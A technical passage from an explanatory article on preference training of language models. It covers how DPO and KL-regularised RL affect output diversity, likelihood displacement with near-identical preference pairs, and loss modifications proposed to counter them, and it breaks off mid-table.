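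Whole responses are harder because two similar responses often use the same word at different positions, where the random numbers would differ. De Mijolla and colleagues therefore reuse the numbers from one position to the next. After each choice, they replace only the chosen token's number and rescale the others to account for their tokens not being chosen. They prove that every token is still sampled according to the model's probabilities.

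In tests on 300 questions and paraphrases, recycling raised the average similarity in meaning between the two answers from 71.2 to 80.1 out of 100 for the base version of Llama 3 8B. For the version trained to follow instructions, whose answers were already very similar, similarity rose only from 85.6 to 87.4.

With the random numbers fixed, a repeated prompt gets the same response every time, so a user who wants ten story ideas needs ten different sets of numbers. De Mijolla and colleagues also warn that a fixed set will favour particular topics and turns of phrase in everything the model writes. A model that usually gets an answer wrong will also do so more consistently. Still, the method shows that answers can agree across prompts without any change to the probabilities behind them.

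### How training amplifies a preference

Ranking answers, unlike correlating them, does change the probabilities. How far a preference should move them has an exact answer for the problem from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO. Leaving out the prompt to keep the notation short, the quantity to maximize is:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

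The first sum is the average reward, and the second, which acts as the penalty, is the KL divergence from the reference model. The ideal model described earlier has this form, where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y)=\beta\log\pi^*(y)-\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)+\beta\log Z$. Put this into $J$, and the reference terms cancel:

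$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z\;-\;\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The second sum is a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal solution. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* treats the problem as updating a belief, with the reference model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence.

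For any two answers $a$ and $b$, the constant $Z$ cancels from the ratio of their probabilities:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose 60% of people prefer $a$ to $b$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward is $\log(0.6/0.4)=\log 1.5$, so training multiplies the reference model's ratio of $a$ to $b$ by $1.5^{1/\beta}$. The table shows the resulting split between $a$ and $b$ for three reference models.

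| Split in the reference model | Beta of 1 | Beta of 0.5 | Beta of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 60/40 | 69/31 | 98/2 |
| 90/10 | 93/7 | 95/5 | 99.8/0.2 |
| 10/90 | 14/86 | 20/80 | 86.5/13.5 |

If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, training with a beta of 1 reproduces the human split. With a beta of 0.1, the ratio grows to 1.5¹⁰, or about 57.7, so a mild preference becomes near-certainty. A user who sampled ten answers would have about an 84% chance of getting $a$ all ten times.

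Preference training can also make a model look far more consistent without using any reworded prompts. If the split between two responses is the same under every wording, expected agreement rises from 0.52 at 60/40 to 0.97 at 98/2.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse, where the model virtually ignores a minority preference. They say that at a beta of 0.1, a preference above 70% becomes a probability above 99%. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, the formula already reaches 99% at a preference of about 61%. A 51/49 preference would become about 60/40, but with no penalty (a beta of 0) the model would give only the majority's answer.

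Xiao and colleagues also show that even with a beta of 1 and a perfect reward model, the reference model must be evenly split to reproduce human preferences, as the first column of the table illustrates. When they sampled pairs of responses from Llama 2 7B and OPT-1.3B, two open models from Meta, the reference model's split was usually close to 100/0 in favor of one response. They suspect that differences in length cause these extreme splits. Near-duplicates usually differ little in length, so their starting splits should tend to be less extreme, leaving beta and the reward with more influence over the result.

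Xiao and colleagues ask for a model to reproduce a 60/40 split among raters only where no single answer is correct. If 60% of raters recognise the right answer to a factual question, a model that gives that answer 98% of the time is better than one that gives it 60% of the time.

### Does the optimum count as collapse?

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use the same ratio to argue that loss of diversity is a natural result of solving the problem correctly.

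The first concerns answers with slightly different rewards. They describe a beta of 0.001 as common. At that setting, if two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the higher-reward answer becomes about 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving beta, so a beta of 0.1 may be mild with one reward model and severe with another.

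The second concerns answers with equal rewards, as when every correct solution earns 1 and every wrong one earns 0. Such answers keep the same ratio as in the reference model, whatever the value of beta. If the reference model produces one good story idea 15 times as often as another equally rewarded one, so does the ideal trained model. Training can remove bad answers, but it can't make a rare good answer more frequent relative to a common one with the same reward. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this also holds when the penalty uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction.

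"Designed to mode collapse" fits the first case better than the second, because with equal rewards the optimum preserves the reference model's balance among good answers, which is a failure only if that balance was already poor. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, that the KL penalty protects against collapse, because every response the reference model can produce keeps some probability. The two papers agree on the mathematics but define collapse differently. For someone who wants ten different ideas, the definition used by GX-Chen and colleagues, that all high-reward answers should have high probability, is more useful, since an idea with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will almost certainly never appear.

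If the reward depends only on meaning, every way of saying "months" earns the same reward. The ratio formula then applies to "months" and "friends" as wholes, and the phrasings within each keep their reference proportions. Responses therefore vary less in meaning but just as much in wording within each meaning. A reward that also favours a certain style would reduce both kinds of variety.

### What the optimum leaves out

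Xiao and colleagues explicitly assume that the model can represent any probability distribution over responses and that training finds the best one. GX-Chen and colleagues also analyze the perfect solution. Actual training stops early. Xiao and colleagues say this reduces the bias but cannot remove it, because the target is biased too.

Actual training can also lose more diversity than the optimum requires. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to produce a random whole number that was either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. By their formula, the ratio of 1s to 2s should not have changed. Instead, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended up with a single answer. Most of these produced only 1s, which were more likely from the start. A very lopsided starting model could explain those runs, but not the ones that ended with only 2s. Chance is a more plausible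 cause. An answer that comes up more often early in training gets more reinforcement, which makes it even more frequent, and a weak penalty does little to pull the model back.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the loss of diversity to maximizing average reward itself. According to the paper, the KL penalty only counteracts this pressure, so its strength needs careful tuning. However, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that one line of Olmo 3 models lost most of its diversity in meaning during SFT and regained a little during reinforcement learning, even though that stage had no KL penalty.

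DPO complicates this because it learns from labels rather than known rewards. If ten people label the same pair and six choose $a$, the DPO loss is lowest at exactly the splits in the table. If the pair has only one label, the preference counts as unanimous, and no finite gap minimizes the loss at any beta. Automatic grading also produces unanimous labels, since a correct answer always beats an incorrect one. The hinge loss that Zhao and colleagues used has no reference model, so the formula for $\pi^*$ does not describe the policy their training should produce.

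The assumption that a model can represent any distribution is most doubtful for near-duplicates. In the formula, the probability of "The number refers to months" can rise while that of "The number refers to friends" falls. But in a neural network, the same parameters produce both sentences, so a training step that lowers the probability of one may also lower that of the other.

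## Controlled tests of preference pairs that are too alike

The DPO loss can fall whether the preferred response becomes more or less probable. For near-duplicates, the direction depends on how much the two responses overlap, both in their text and in the model's internal representations.

### What cancels when two responses begin alike

The log probabilities of two near-duplicates have identical terms until the responses diverge, so those terms drop out of the difference that DPO works with:

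$$\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)=\sum_{t\ge m}\log\pi(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})-\sum_{t\ge m}\log\pi(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})$$

Here $m$ is the position of the first token that differs. The terms are equal for any model parameters, so their gradients also cancel exactly. For the "months" and "friends" sentences, the whole training signal therefore comes from the last word, and DPO, unlike SFT, does not directly raise or lower the probability of the shared opening.

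After the first difference, even identical words no longer cancel. If the sentences continued "months of being grounded" and "friends of being grounded", the last three words would follow different contexts and have different probabilities. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies this in models that turn text into structured records, where a right and a wrong record may differ in one label but share all their field names and punctuation. It uses the term "gradient dilution" for a training signal that spreads over tokens that don't affect correctness. By the formula above, only tokens from the first difference onwards can cause this dilution.

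A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, then converts the scores to probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to add up to one. If training could adjust each logit separately, a small DPO step at the first differing token would raise the logit of "months" by some amount $\varepsilon$, lower that of "friends" by the same amount and leave all others unchanged. The log probability of "months" would change by $\varepsilon(1-p_{\text{months}}+p_{\text{friends}})$, which is never negative. The preferred word could not lose probability, so displacement at this position requires that changing one logit also changes others.

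### A toy model with one hidden number

In a real model, the logits of different tokens are linked. The model condenses the text so far into a long list of numbers, the hidden embedding. Every token in the vocabulary has its own list of the same length, its unembedding. A token's logit is the inner product of the two lists, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. Changing the hidden embedding therefore changes many logits at once.

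A hypothetical model has a single hidden number $h$ and three possible answers, with unembeddings of −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". A trainer wants the model to prefer "No" to "Never".

| Answer | Logit | Probability at h = 0 | Probability at h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | −h | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Never (dispreferred) | −2h | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Yes | +h | 0.33 | 0.84 |

The gap between the logits of "No" and "Never" is $-h-(-2h)=h$, so DPO increases $h$. When $h$ goes from 0 to 1, "No" becomes 2.7 times as probable as "Never", and with a beta of 1 the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.313. Training has succeeded by that measure, but the model now usually answers "Yes" because increasing $h$ lowers the logits of both "No" and "Never".

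The example is deliberately restricted. A real hidden embedding has thousands of entries, so some direction usually favours "No" over both other answers, and training can also change the unembeddings. The toy model proves only that displacement can happen with one pair of one-word answers.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, give a general test for a single small step of DPO. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log probabilities, that is, the directions in which the parameters would have to move to raise each one fastest. Then

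$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w\mid x)\approx C\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\approx C\big(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\lVert g_l\rVert^2\big)$$

where $C$ is positive and the angle brackets denote an inner product. The preferred response loses probability if the overlap $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ exceeds the squared length of its own gradient. In the toy model at $h=0$, $g_w$ is −1/3 and $g_l$ is −4/3, so the overlap is 4/9 against a squared length of 1/9, and "No" falls. If the preferred response has the longer gradient, a large overlap makes both responses more probable instead. In practice the dispreferred response often had the longer gradient, and both fell.

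Yuan, Zeng and colleagues also show in simplified settings that the overlap grows as the two responses share more tokens. In their analysis, training works as intended on pairs that differ only at the last token, which is consistent with the calculation with separate logits. When pairs differ in the middle, both responses tend to lose probability.

### Training on a single word

Training a full model on pairs that differ only in the last token is not guaranteed to be safe. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues trained three open models to prefer one word to another. The prompts came from Persona, a dataset of statements that the model must agree or disagree with in one token. After one pass of SFT on the preferred words, the researchers ran DPO on a single random prompt, repeating the experiment for ten prompts. The table gives the largest fall at any point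 in training, averaged over those runs.

| Model | Preference | Probability of the preferred word | Notable words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | A variant of "no", and several of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "no", and "yes" and "Yeah" |
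| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "sure", and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The largest fall in probability, 0.96, was harmless. Models treat "Yes", "yes" and "Yes" with a space in front as different tokens, and the probability moved from one to the others. Razin and colleagues call this kind of displacement benign, and call it catastrophic when the probability moves to much worse responses. The benign cases in the table came from pairs of words with opposite meanings. When the two words in a pair meant nearly the same thing, some of the probability moved to words with the opposite meaning.

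Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, large numbers of examples, long responses or the SFT stage. In these runs, it occurred with one example and one-token responses. It also occurred with IPO, another pairwise loss, and in base models without SFT. None of the suspected factors is therefore necessary, though each could still make displacement worse.

Razin and colleagues explain the results with a simplified model in which training can adjust every hidden embedding freely and moves in infinitely small steps. For one-token responses, their first theorem states that the log probability of the preferred token falls faster the larger this quantity is:

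$$\langle W_w,W_l\rangle+\sum_{z\neq w,l}\pi(z\mid x)\,\langle W_z,\;W_w-W_l\rangle$$

Here $W_z$ is the unembedding of token $z$, $w$ is the preferred token, and $l$ is the dispreferred token. The first term is large when $w$ and $l$ have similar unembeddings. The second is large when the unembeddings of other probable tokens point in the direction of $W_w - W_l$. In the toy model at $h=0$, the first term is 2 and the second is 1/3.

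Their second theorem shows that the tokens that gain the most probability are those with the largest $\langle W_z,W_w-W_l\rangle$. In the toy model, this inner product is 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Subtracting one word's unembedding from another's removes much of what the two words have in common. "No" and "Never" presumably share negation, so the difference between them may point towards words that have little to do with "No".

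### A score for finding harmful pairs

For longer responses, a third theorem adds the hidden embeddings at every position. Its exact form has a coefficient for each pair of positions, and these coefficients turned out to be mostly positive in the models and datasets that the researchers checked. Setting them all to one gives the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y_w,y_l)=\langle S_w,S_l\rangle-\lVert S_w\rVert^2,\qquad S_i=\sum_{k=1}^{|y_i|}h_{x,\,y_{i,<k}}$$

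Here $h_{x,\,y_{i,<k}}$ is the hidden embedding just before token $k$ of response $i$, so $S_i$ is the sum of the embeddings from which the model predicts that response. The theory implies that a higher score means more displacement. For example, with two-dimensional embeddings and $S_w=(2,0)$, the score is −4 if $S_l=(0,2)$, 0 if $S_l=(2,0)$ and +4 if $S_l=(4,0)$.

As the last case shows, a dispreferred response whose hidden embeddings have a larger sum can score above an exact copy of the preferred response, so CHES doesn't measure similarity alone. Razin and colleagues noticed that the dispreferred response was often the longer one in high-scoring pairs. In Llama 3 8B, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive, so each extra token in the dispreferred response tends to raise the score.

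CHES is zero for the two sentences about the number. The embeddings that predict "months" and "friends" come from the same preceding text, so $S_w=S_l$ (unless the calculation includes the marker that ends a response). Zero is the highest score when the vectors $S_w$ and $S_l$ have the same length, but pairs with a long dispreferred response can exceed it. The score also doesn't depend on the two final words, whose unembeddings decided the outcome in the one-word runs.

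To test the CHES score, the researchers used it to rank all the pairs in UltraFeedback, a large public preference dataset, and took five groups of 512 pairs around the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles. They ran DPO on each group separately, three times per model. In all three models, the higher a group's CHES score, the greater the displacement. The log probability of preferred responses fell sharply in the highest group and rose somewhat in the lowest. The results were similar on a second dataset, AlpacaFarm.

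Edit distance did not predict displacement. Pal and colleagues suggested in 2024 that pairs with few textual differences caused it, but when Razin and colleagues grouped pairs by edit distance, the preferred responses gained probability in nearly every group. The inner product of the two responses' last hidden embeddings was no better a predictor.

This is good evidence that CHES finds the troublesome pairs in an ordinary dataset. It is weaker evidence that close textual similarity is harmless, because UltraFeedback probably contains few pairs that differ by only a word or two. Such pairs may behave differently from pairs that are similar only relative to the rest of the dataset. *GAW-PO* (2026) still describes displacement as a particular problem for responses that differ in only a few tokens.

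### Refusal training that lowered refusal rates

Razin and colleagues' most worrying result came from trying to make two moderately safe models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT, refuse more of the unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, a benchmark for testing refusals. Each model wrote two responses to each request, and a judge model marked which were refusals. If only one response was a refusal, it was the preferred response. Otherwise, a reward model chose between them.

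Because the models already refused most requests, over 70% of the prompts produced two refusals, one of which became the dispreferred response. These pairs were near-duplicates in meaning but not necessarily in wording. DPO on the full set cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% in Gemma-2B-IT. Held-out prompts showed similar drops. Breaking ties at random made little difference, so the drops were not caused by how the reward model ranked refusals.

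Refusals dropped both when the researchers trained only on pairs of two non-refusals and when they trained only on pairs of two refusals. Rewarding one harmful answer over another, as the non-refusal pairs do, therefore can't be the only cause. In the refusal pairs, every preferred response was a refusal and the training set contained no harmful text.

Adding an SFT term on the preferred response prevented the drop in refusal rate. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate further than the SFT term did. The researchers got similar results when they kept up to 15% of pairs, but the refusal rate dropped again beyond that, so filtering means discarding at least 85% of the data. Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals had higher CHES scores than pairs with one of each, so dropping pairs of the same type might give part of the benefit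 without computing CHES scores.

Zhao and colleagues' consistency method already drops pairs with tied grades, so it never does the equivalent of training one good refusal against another. It keeps pairs like "months" and "friends", which have similar text but different grades. The refusal experiment did not test such pairs.

Since the researchers changed the pairs and kept the rest of the training the same, these experiments are strong evidence about cause. They are much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in general training, because the models had at most 8 billion parameters and each run had one narrow goal. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO often improves general instruction following, so displacement may often be benign there. A model trained on many kinds of request at once also gets other signals that could counteract a shift from "No" to "Yes".

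### Interference between pairs

Training on many pairs adds another source of displacement. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) took one DPO step on a single pair. The preferred response gained probability, the dispreferred one lost some, and unrelated responses barely changed. A response similar in meaning to the preferred one also gained probability, although it was not in the training data. When they took a step on a whole dataset, many preferred responses lost probability. They attribute this partly to spillover, where the update for one response also changes the probabilities of related ones.

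This seems to conflict with the one-word runs, in which a single pair was enough, but one step on one pair is a much milder test than a full training run. In *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) followed a half-billion-parameter model over many steps and found that the preferred response slowly became more likely, then less likely. The quantity $\lVert g_w\rVert^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ went from positive to negative during training. A short test can therefore miss displacement that comes later.

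Spillover could help or hurt contrastive consistency training. If raising the probability of "The number refers to months" also raises that of "It means two months", the model keeps more than one way of giving the right answer. But if "The number refers to friends" is the dispreferred response to this prompt, lowering its probability could also lower that of a sentence of the same form that is correct for another prompt.

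### The squeezing effect

Pushing an improbable response down can concentrate probability on the outputs that were already most probable, which *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) calls the squeezing effect. When training lowers the log probability of a token $l$ by following its gradient, the logit of $l$ falls and every other token's logit rises in proportion to its own current probability. The logit of a token with a probability of 0.8 rises 80 times as much as that of a token with a probability of 0.01. After rescaling, the most probable other token always gains probability and most of the improbable ones lose it. The effect is strongest when $l$ was already improbable, because little probability is left to take from it.

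To test this, they trained small models, with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked 500 of the prompts. At each position in the preferred response, they recorded the log probability of the token the model considered most likely. The sum of these log probabilities rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, while every other kind of response they tracked became less probable. The probability of paraphrases of the preferred response fell faster than that of the response itself. This suggests less varied wording across responses to the same prompt, since the model moved away from other ways of expressing the same answer. *SPS* (2026) describes the same effect in reinforcement learning and links it to reduced diversity.

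At the first differing token of a near-duplicate pair, however, the squeezing effect cancels. Pushing "friends" down raises the other logits in proportion to their probabilities, and pushing "months" up lowers them by the same amounts, because both pushes act on the same probabilities. The downward push is left uncancelled only at later tokens, where the preceding text differs between the two responses. Ren and Sutherland used ordinary preference datasets, so their figures probably overstate the effect for pairs that differ only at the end.

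The source of the responses also matters. In a fixed dataset, people or other models wrote both responses, and the model being trained may assign both a low probability. Zhao and colleagues sampled their candidates from the model itself. Ren and Sutherland expect this to reduce squeezing, because a model's own answers seldom have a very low probability.

### Where the lost probability goes

Jian and colleagues state as a theorem that when the preferred response loses probability, most of the lost probability goes to the model's most probable output. They tested this by asking a small model for 11 × 12 and training it to prefer five correct responses to five incorrect ones. They left the model's most probable response out of the training pairs, but it still gained probability, as did the correct responses. The theorem can't hold in every case, because in the one-word runs on Llama 3 8B, "Yes"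 was itself the most probable output, with a probability of 0.99, and it fell to 0.03.

Where the probability moves, and how that affects diversity, therefore depends on both the starting probabilities and the geometry of the embeddings. Suppose the toy model starts with "No" at 90% and the other two answers at 5% each, with everything else unchanged. "No" and "Never" count as one meaning.

| h | No | Never | Yes | Chance that two answers differ in meaning |
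|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.08 |

The diversity of meaning among responses to the same prompt first quadruples, then falls below where it began. By the end, the model is about as consistent as before but gives the opposite answer. Comparing only diversity or agreement before and after training would show almost no change. Agreement across prompts would drop if the model shifted further toward "Yes" under one wording than under another, then recover if all wordings ended at "Yes".

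When benign displacement moves probability from "Yes" to several other spellings, wording becomes more varied but meaning stays the same. Squeezing makes wording less varied, and meaning too if the favoured output already had most of the probability. None of these studies sampled repeated answers from the trained models to measure which pattern is more common.

### Changes to the loss

The hinge loss that Zhao and colleagues used limits displacement but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the toy model starts with "No" at 0.30, "Never" at 0.40 and "Yes" at 0.30. The hinge loss raises $h$ until "No" and "Never" are both at 0.26, then stops. By then, "Yes" has risen to 0.47.

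Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, weaken the push on a dispreferred response once it has become improbable. They multiply its term $\Delta_l$ in the DPO loss by a gate

$$g=\sigma\big(\alpha(s-\tau)\big)$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, $\tau$ is 0.10 and $\alpha$ is 50. The gate is about 0.99 when the average token has a probability of 0.2, 0.5 at 0.1, and 0.08 at 0.05. They compared several losses on Pythia-410M, a small open model, with results in log probability:

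| Method | Change in the gap | Change in the preferred response | Change in unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| SFT on both responses, then DPO | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gated DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

DPO opened a large gap between preferred and dispreferred responses but made the preferred ones about 150,000 times less probable on average. The gate reversed that drop, but so did Cal-DPO, an older method that steers the implied rewards towards fixed targets. The second row shows a repair proposed by Ren and Sutherland, who reasoned that a dispreferred response causes less squeezing if it is no longer improbable. ChatGPT preferred the repaired model's answers 69% of the time after four passes of DPO. In the later comparison, the repair somewhat reduced the drop in probability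 for unrelated responses but not for preferred ones.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces the penalty behind DPO. It writes the penalty as an average of $f(t)$, where $t$ is a response's current probability divided by its reference probability, and shows that the DPO loss is the same whether the penalty covers all responses or only those in the dataset. In the second case, the penalty for a response in the dataset is smallest where $f$ has its minimum. For the KL divergence, $f(t)=t\log t$, and the minimum is at $t=1/e$, or about 0.37. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, the best solution gives every response in the dataset at most about 37% of its reference probability.

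Their alternative, SquaredPO, uses $f(t)=\tfrac12(\log t)^2$, which has its minimum at $t=1$. This effectively gives each response its own beta, equal to the usual beta divided by $t$, so a response that falls to half its reference probability has its beta doubled. They tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a dataset of forum-post summaries. After one pass over the data, the DPO model's summaries beat those of the original model 51.8% of the time, compared with 50.8% for SquaredPO. After four passes, DPO's win rate was only 34.7%, while SquaredPO's was 51.0%. SquaredPO prevented the damage from long training but barely improved on the original model.

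Preferred responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. Among preferred responses whose probability fell in the first pass, 99.63% kept falling in each of the next three passes under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. Pipano and colleagues prove that a minimum at 1 or above is necessary to prevent displacement, but they don't prove that it is sufficient.

Other fixes treat particular pairs or tokens differently. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses DPO when the two responses have clearly different quality ratings and SFT on the preferred one when the ratings are close. Responses with similar text can have very different ratings, so this method would still apply DPO to "months" and "friends", where one answer is plainly wrong. Fodeh and colleagues add an imitation term only for preferred tokens that the model finds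 improbable, which suits near-duplicates better because it can act on the one label that matters. *GAW-PO* keeps every pair but reduces the penalty on dispreferred tokens according to how their gradients interact with those of preferred responses.

An SFT term on the whole preferred response is simpler, and Zhao and colleagues had already used one. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) warn in *Rethinking DPO* that it easily outweighs the DPO term. With a beta of 0.1 and an SFT weight of 1, the SFT term pushes up the preferred response's probability at least ten times as hard as the DPO term does, and the imbalance grows as DPO's push weakens. A much smaller SFT weight leaves displacement largely uncorrected.

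They propose Bounded-DPO, which replaces the dispreferred response's probability in the loss with a mixture of its current and reference probabilities. With equal weights, the mixture can't fall below half the reference probability, so pushing the response's current probability towards zero does little to lower the loss. For a dataset with one pair, they prove that the preferred response also keeps at least half its reference probability, as long as the loss falls at every step.

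For the same one-pair case, they prove that the loss is lowest when the preferred response has a probability of 1. That rules out displacement, but it also gives every other answer, including "It means two months", a probability of 0. Minimizing the ordinary DPO loss does not require putting all the probability on one answer. A loss that protects the preferred response can therefore reduce diversity.

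## Comparisons of preference datasets by how much the two responses differ

A trainer can change the pairs instead of the loss. The refusal experiment suggests avoiding pairs that are too alike, but some researchers make the two responses as similar as they can. They do this because a preference label carries very little information, since it marks which response is better but not why.

Suppose the preferred response is "Good question! She means two months" and the dispreferred one is "The number refers to friends". The first is better because it says "months", but the label is equally consistent with a preference for cheerful openings, and a model can lower the loss by learning either. If the preferred response is instead "The number refers to months", the two responses differ only in the word that makes one better.

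Irrelevant differences can have very large effects. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, whose responses averaged 5.9 bold section headings. DPO on pairs with three headings in the preferred response and two in the rejected one raised the average to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. SFT on the three-heading responses instead lowered the average from 5.9 to 4.4, and DPO on pairs in which both responses had three headings left it almost unchanged, at 6.1. DPO can therefore push a model far beyond the preferred response in whatever direction separates the two responses.

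A formula shows why this could cost a model some of its variety. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, consider preferred responses drawn from one distribution, $\pi_w$, and dispreferred responses drawn independently from another, $\pi_l$. The DPO loss is then lowest at

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

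Suppose every response means "months", but 60% of the preferred responses and 50% of the dispreferred ones use the phrasing "The number refers to", while the rest use "It means". The preferred share divided by the dispreferred share is 1.2 for the first phrasing and 0.8 for the second, which favours the first by a factor of 1.5. With a beta of 0.1, this small imbalance, unrelated to quality, would take a reference model that used both phrasings equally often to using the first 98% of the time.

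Both responses in a near-duplicate pair use the same phrasing, so the loss never compares different phrasings. In theory, near-duplicates could therefore protect the diversity of wording among responses to the same prompt, although a real network can't adjust each probability separately.

### Minimal revisions by a stronger model

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, made pairs of similar responses with a method they call Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR). Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered a prompt, and GPT-4-turbo revised the answer to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging while keeping most of the text. The revision became the preferred response and the original the dispreferred one. In one example, the original answer says that two of the five restaurants in a table are in Paris, and the revision corrects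 this to three. The revision also adds a remark about the city's status as a culinary capital, so even a "minimal" revision can introduce differences unrelated to the error.

Three more datasets, built from the same 32,000 prompts, serve as comparisons. In the on-policy dataset, Llama wrote both responses and GPT-4-turbo chose the better one. The off-policy dataset used existing responses from other models. In the "stronger preferred" dataset, GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred response from scratch and Llama wrote the dispreferred one. This last dataset is a control because it keeps the stronger writer but drops the revision.

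| Dataset | Jaccard similarity | Edit distance in characters |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 43.1% | 1,108 |
| On-policy | 39.1% | 1,258 |
| Stronger preferred | 24.4% | 1,607 |
| Off-policy | 18.1% | 1,203 |

Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct tokens that two responses share, divided by the number that appear in either. If each word is a token, "The number refers to months" and "The number refers to friends" share four of six, or 67%, and are six character edits apart. The CLAIR pairs are much less similar than these two sentences, and only slightly more similar than two ordinary answers from the same model, which are what Zhao and colleagues used as candidates.

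### Anchoring each probability

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also changed the loss, because DPO leaves open whether the preferred response becomes more or less probable. Their Anchored Preference Optimization (APO) comes in two main versions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}}=-\sigma(r_w)+\sigma(r_l),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}}=\sigma(r_w)-\sigma(r_w-r_l)$$

Here $r_i=\beta\Delta_i$, so $r_w$ is zero at the start of training and positive once the preferred response has gained probability. APO-zero raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the dispreferred one. APO-down lowers both, the dispreferred one more. This makes sense when the model already writes better answers than the preferred ones. In the off-policy dataset, about 80% of the preferred responses came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

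DPO always gives the upward and downward pushes the same weight. APO-zero gives each its own weight, $\sigma(r)(1-\sigma(r))$, which is largest at $r=0$. If the dispreferred response has fallen to $r_l=-3$ and the preferred one is still at zero, DPO's weight on both is only 0.047. APO-zero has nearly stopped pushing the dispreferred response down, with a weight of 0.045, but still pushes the preferred one up with the maximum weight of 0.25.

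Anchoring determines whether the loss pushes each response's probability up or down, but not where the probabilities end up. On the first step, APO-zero's two weights are equal, so its gradient points in the same direction as DPO's and can cause the same displacement. Over a full run, however, the losses behaved differently. On held-out pairs, APO-zero left both responses with the highest probabilities relative to the reference model, and APO-down left them with the lowest. DPO behaved like APO-zero at first and then like APO-down.

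The next table gives the change in Llama's score on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. Llama scored 41.45% before training. Each cell shows the best of 18 checkpoints, with the average over all 18 in parentheses.

| Dataset | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
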